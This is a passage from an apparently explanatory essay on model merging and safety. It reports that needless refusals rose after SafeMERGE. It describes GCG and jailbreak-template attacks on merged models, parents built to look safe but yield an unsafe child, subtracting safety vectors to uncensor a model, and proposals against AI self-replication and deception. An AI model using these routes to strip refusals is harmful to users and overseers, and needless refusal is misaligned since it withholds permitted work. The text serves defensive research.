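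In Farn and colleagues' merge, the aligned ancestor corresponds to the commercial variety and the new skill to disease resistance. But averaging dilutes the skill along with everything else. Six equal merges with the ancestor would leave only 1.6% of the specialist's weight changes. In Gilestro's six-generation experiment, lineages that repeatedly merged with an ancestor finished well behind those that never merged.

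SafeMERGE is closer to what breeders do, since it keeps some of the specialist's layers unchanged and alters others. MergeAlign fits the comparison less well because it uses a sibling instead of an ancestor.

### When refusals spread too far

A model that refused every request would get a perfect score for safety. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, applied SafeMERGE to five models specialized in medicine, law and finance, then gave them 1,000 harmless instructions. Needless refusals rose by 15 percentage points on average. This problem could easily fail to show up in mathematics scores, because mathematics questions sound nothing like harmful requests.

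Chhabra and colleagues propose an alternative called SPECTRA, which transfers one direction of internal activity instead of merging whole sets of weights. They find the direction, r, by subtracting the aligned model's average activity on harmless prompts from its average activity on harmful ones. They then change a weight matrix W in the specialist to

W + αrr^⊤ΠW,

where α sets the strength, and Π keeps only the part of the layer's output that is most active on harmful prompts. A harmless prompt should therefore trigger little of the added push towards refusing.

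SPECTRA raised needless refusals by only 0.2 points on average, but its protection varied between models. The success rate of GCG, an attack that searches for a string of text that will defeat a model's refusals, fell from 66% to 1% for a Gemma finance specialist, but only from 66% to 43% for a Llama-2 law specialist. Chhabra and colleagues also tuned the settings separately for each model, and they too were testing a rival to their own method.

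Refusals can displace the other parent's skill in a merge. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026), every merge between a model trained to refuse and a model trained to classify text kept the refusals but lost most of the ability to classify. The refusal model's weight changes were four to five times as large as the classifier's in each layer. If two task vectors are at right angles and one is 4.5 times as long as the other, the longer one accounts for about 95% of the squared length of their sum. A developer can check for such an imbalance before merging and reduce the larger vector's coefficient.

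### Why the safe parent has to be a relative

RESTA, MergeAlign, SafeMERGE and merging with an ancestor all add or subtract weights at matching positions. These positions still correspond after fine-tuning within a model family, but not between families. Even if a safety vector from Llama had the right dimensions for Qwen, it would change unrelated weights.

SPECTRA provides some evidence that the directions match too. GCG attacks succeeded against an unmodified medical specialist model 31% of the time. In a simpler version of the method, adding the specialist's own refusal direction lowered this to 25%, while adding its aligned ancestor's direction to the same layer lowered it to 4%.

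Using merging to make a model safe is limited in practice by the need for a related model. MergeAlign requires an aligned sibling, and merging with an ancestor works only if the ancestor was aligned. RESTA and SafeMERGE can create some of the models they need, but only by training them from the same family. If a family has no safe member, someone has to make one, and a safe model from another family can help by writing example refusals for training.

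A related model that is only moderately safe also limits how much safety a repair can restore. Ma and colleagues tested SubSafe-Merge, which removes any part of a task vector in the directions that separate a base model from its uncensored version. In merges with an uncensored parent, it reduced harmful answers from 46% to 18% for Qwen and from 31% to 18% for Llama, with almost no change in mathematical skill. For Mistral, it reduced them from 59% to 48%, which was Mistral's rate before the merge.

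### What to check before publishing a merge

Checking the parent models' records is the easiest first step. A publisher can look up each parent's base model, training data, licence and earlier merges, and see whether anyone has deliberately removed its refusals. If the records are missing, comparing weights can sometimes reveal the parents.

A parent model's weights are a less reliable guide to safety than its behavior. Ma and colleagues screened parents by measuring how much of each task vector lay in the refusal-related directions. The share was 99% for an uncensored model and about 0.1% for mathematics and coding specialists. But they had used the uncensored model to find those directions, so its high score was nearly guaranteed. A model fine-tuned on ordinary instructions scored only 3.4%, yet merging it into Qwen raised harmful answers from 20% to 28%. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that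 giving the parent harmful requests is a more sensitive test.

The publisher can then give all the parents the same questions and look for disagreements. To test safety, the questions should include harmful requests and harmless ones that sound alarming, such as how to kill a computer process. If one parent refuses and another answers, the child's behaviour is hard to predict. Agreement between the parents is not enough to approve a merge, because disagreement predicted failed merges only moderately well in Gilestro's experiments, which measured accuracy rather than safety.

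The child itself needs the most thorough testing, with questions that were not used to choose its mixing weights. Suppose a developer makes 20 children that all give harmful answers to 10% of requests, and tests each on a different random set of 200 requests. Each measured rate has a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points, so the lowest of the 20 will be about 6% on average, even though that child is no safer than the others. Retesting it on new requests would give about 10% on average. The same problem arises if the developer tries many values of a coefficient or threshold.

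Testing a model on a fixed list of requests also reveals little about how well it resists attacks. Ma and colleagues found that merging a mathematics specialist into Qwen or Llama produced models that looked equally safe on direct requests. They then tried each harmful request in six publicly known jailbreak templates, which are standard wordings meant to get around refusals. At least one template worked on 66% to 76% of requests for the Qwen merges, but on only 22% to 24% for the Llama merges.

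A merge of Gemma-2-9B gave harmful answers to 2% of direct requests and 60% of requests that used the attack templates. The unmerged Gemma was just as vulnerable to the templates, at 64%, so the weakness came from the base. Each rate comes from a sample of 50 requests, but the gap between 2% and 60% is much too large to be chance. A publisher should therefore run the same attacks on the merged model and its base to learn how vulnerable the merged model is and whether merging made it worse.

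Finally, the tests should include harmless requests, to detect excessive refusals, and questions from each parent model's specialist field. The specialist questions are needed because Zhou and Rodolà's merged models sometimes still gave dangerous medical advice after their broader misalignment had almost disappeared.

### Why testing the parents is not enough

A safety test applies only to the weights that were tested, and a merged child has new, untested weights. The merge may have halved the weight changes that taught a parent to refuse, or combined changes that were harmless separately. Suppose a model answers a harmful request when some internal signal exceeds 1. Parent A's and parent B's weight changes each raise the signal from 0 to 0.6, so both parents refuse. If the effects add up, a child made by adding both task vectors has a signal of 1.2 and answers, while a child made by averaging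 them has a signal of 0.6 and refuses.

The parents' test results are the same in both cases, so they cannot show which child is safe. In practice, some of Hammoud and colleagues' merges were less safe than every parent, and Li and colleagues deliberately built parents that looked safe but produced an unsafe child when merged.

A hub also cannot test every possible child in advance. Ten parents allow 1,013 combinations of two or more, and each combination allows any number of shares and formulas.

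### What model hubs could require

A hub such as Hugging Face could require every merge to list all its parents, their exact versions, the formula and the coefficients. If someone later found a flaw in a parent, the hub could warn the people using its descendants. Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact AI agents, systems that act on their own, to keep such records for adapters, merges, prompts, stored memories and tools. Requiring records for every hobbyist's merge would be a much larger demand. The records would also miss unpublished merges, and some publishers would list false parents.

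Retesting after each merge is practical if the test is simple. Testing all 14,455 models labelled as merges on Hugging Face in February 2026 with the 400 harmful requests that Ma and colleagues used would require about 5.8 million answers. Attacks such as GCG take far more computing because they run many rounds of search for each request. A hub could give every merge the simple test and reserve the attacks for merges that many people download or that power agents. It would have to keep some test requests secret, or developers could tune their merges to pass.

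Hubs could also edit weights before sharing them. *LoRAShield* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for adapters that teach an image generator to draw a particular person or style. The owner names unwanted subjects, such as violence, and the platform edits the adapter so that it no longer helps to produce them. Editing takes about 14 seconds and needs none of the owner's training images. Chen and colleagues designed the method to work even when users write misleading prompts or combine the adapter with a second, harmful one. They did not consider attackers who retrain the adapter, arguing that this would spoil its original function. The method also cannot protect unedited copies that people have already downloaded.

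### Weights that resist merging

A developer could try to prevent merging by reordering and rescaling a model's hidden units before publishing it. The model would work as before, but merging it with a sibling would fail.

Shuffling a model's units would probably protect it only weakly, because anyone with the original base model could use it as a guide to put them back in order. Ainsworth and colleagues' algorithm does this in minutes for small networks that were trained separately, and a fine-tuned model is much closer to its base than those networks were to each other. Rotating a transformer's internal coordinates would be harder to undo, although Li and Shen's method already reverses much of this kind of mismatch. An attacker could also ignore the weights and train another model on the protected model's answers.

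Such protection would also block useful merges. A specialist model with scrambled weights could not receive a safety vector from its aligned sibling, and existing adapters for its family would stop working on it. Scrambling therefore makes most sense for a developer who worries more about copying than about later repairs.

### Controlling replication

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want broader controls because they fear that AI systems will begin to evolve outside human control. In their abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, they propose restricting replication, treating model variants as genetic material, and changing selection pressures so that deception brings no advantage. According to The Brighter Side of News, the proposals include human approval before a system deploys or hosts itself, checks on the origins of adapters and merges, licensing, audits, and routine tests for deception.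 The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says the main demand is "absolute and complete" centralised human control over AI reproduction.

Müller and colleagues defend acting now by citing the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. They add that policy should address the worst possible outcomes when these include the collapse of society. But the principle as they quote it covers only cost-effective measures, so each proposed rule must still be shown to be cost-effective. Requiring approval for every merge would affect a great many legitimate users, while requiring it before an agent can rent computers and copy itself would affect few.

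Rana and Singh's version is easier to apply because it depends on what a system can do. They propose that agents should not be able to acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision, and that each variant should have a digital signature that its developer can revoke. Few of these rules would affect an ordinary merged model that only answers questions.

Strict rules on merging would burden open research. Akiba and colleagues' search built 1,000 merged models, and reviewing each for half an hour would have taken 500 hours. A rule covering only published or deployed merges would have required one review, of the final model. Rules against unsafe models could also hinder safety research. Bhardwaj and colleagues had to make a model that answers harmful questions to calculate their safety vector, and Ma and colleagues relied on public uncensored models to find the directions that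 SubSafe-Merge removes. Researchers would need an exemption, which large laboratories could probably obtain more easily than students or hobbyists.

Enforcement becomes much harder once weights are public. A hub can delete a model's page, but not the copies on other people's computers. Revoking a signature stops a model only on systems that check signatures. Safety vectors can also be misused, since anyone who has one can subtract it from a model as easily as add it. A hub's rules can still prevent many accidental losses of safety, because a publisher who wants a safe model has good reason to run the tests. But they can't stop someone who wants an uncensored model from merging it privately and sharing it elsewhere.
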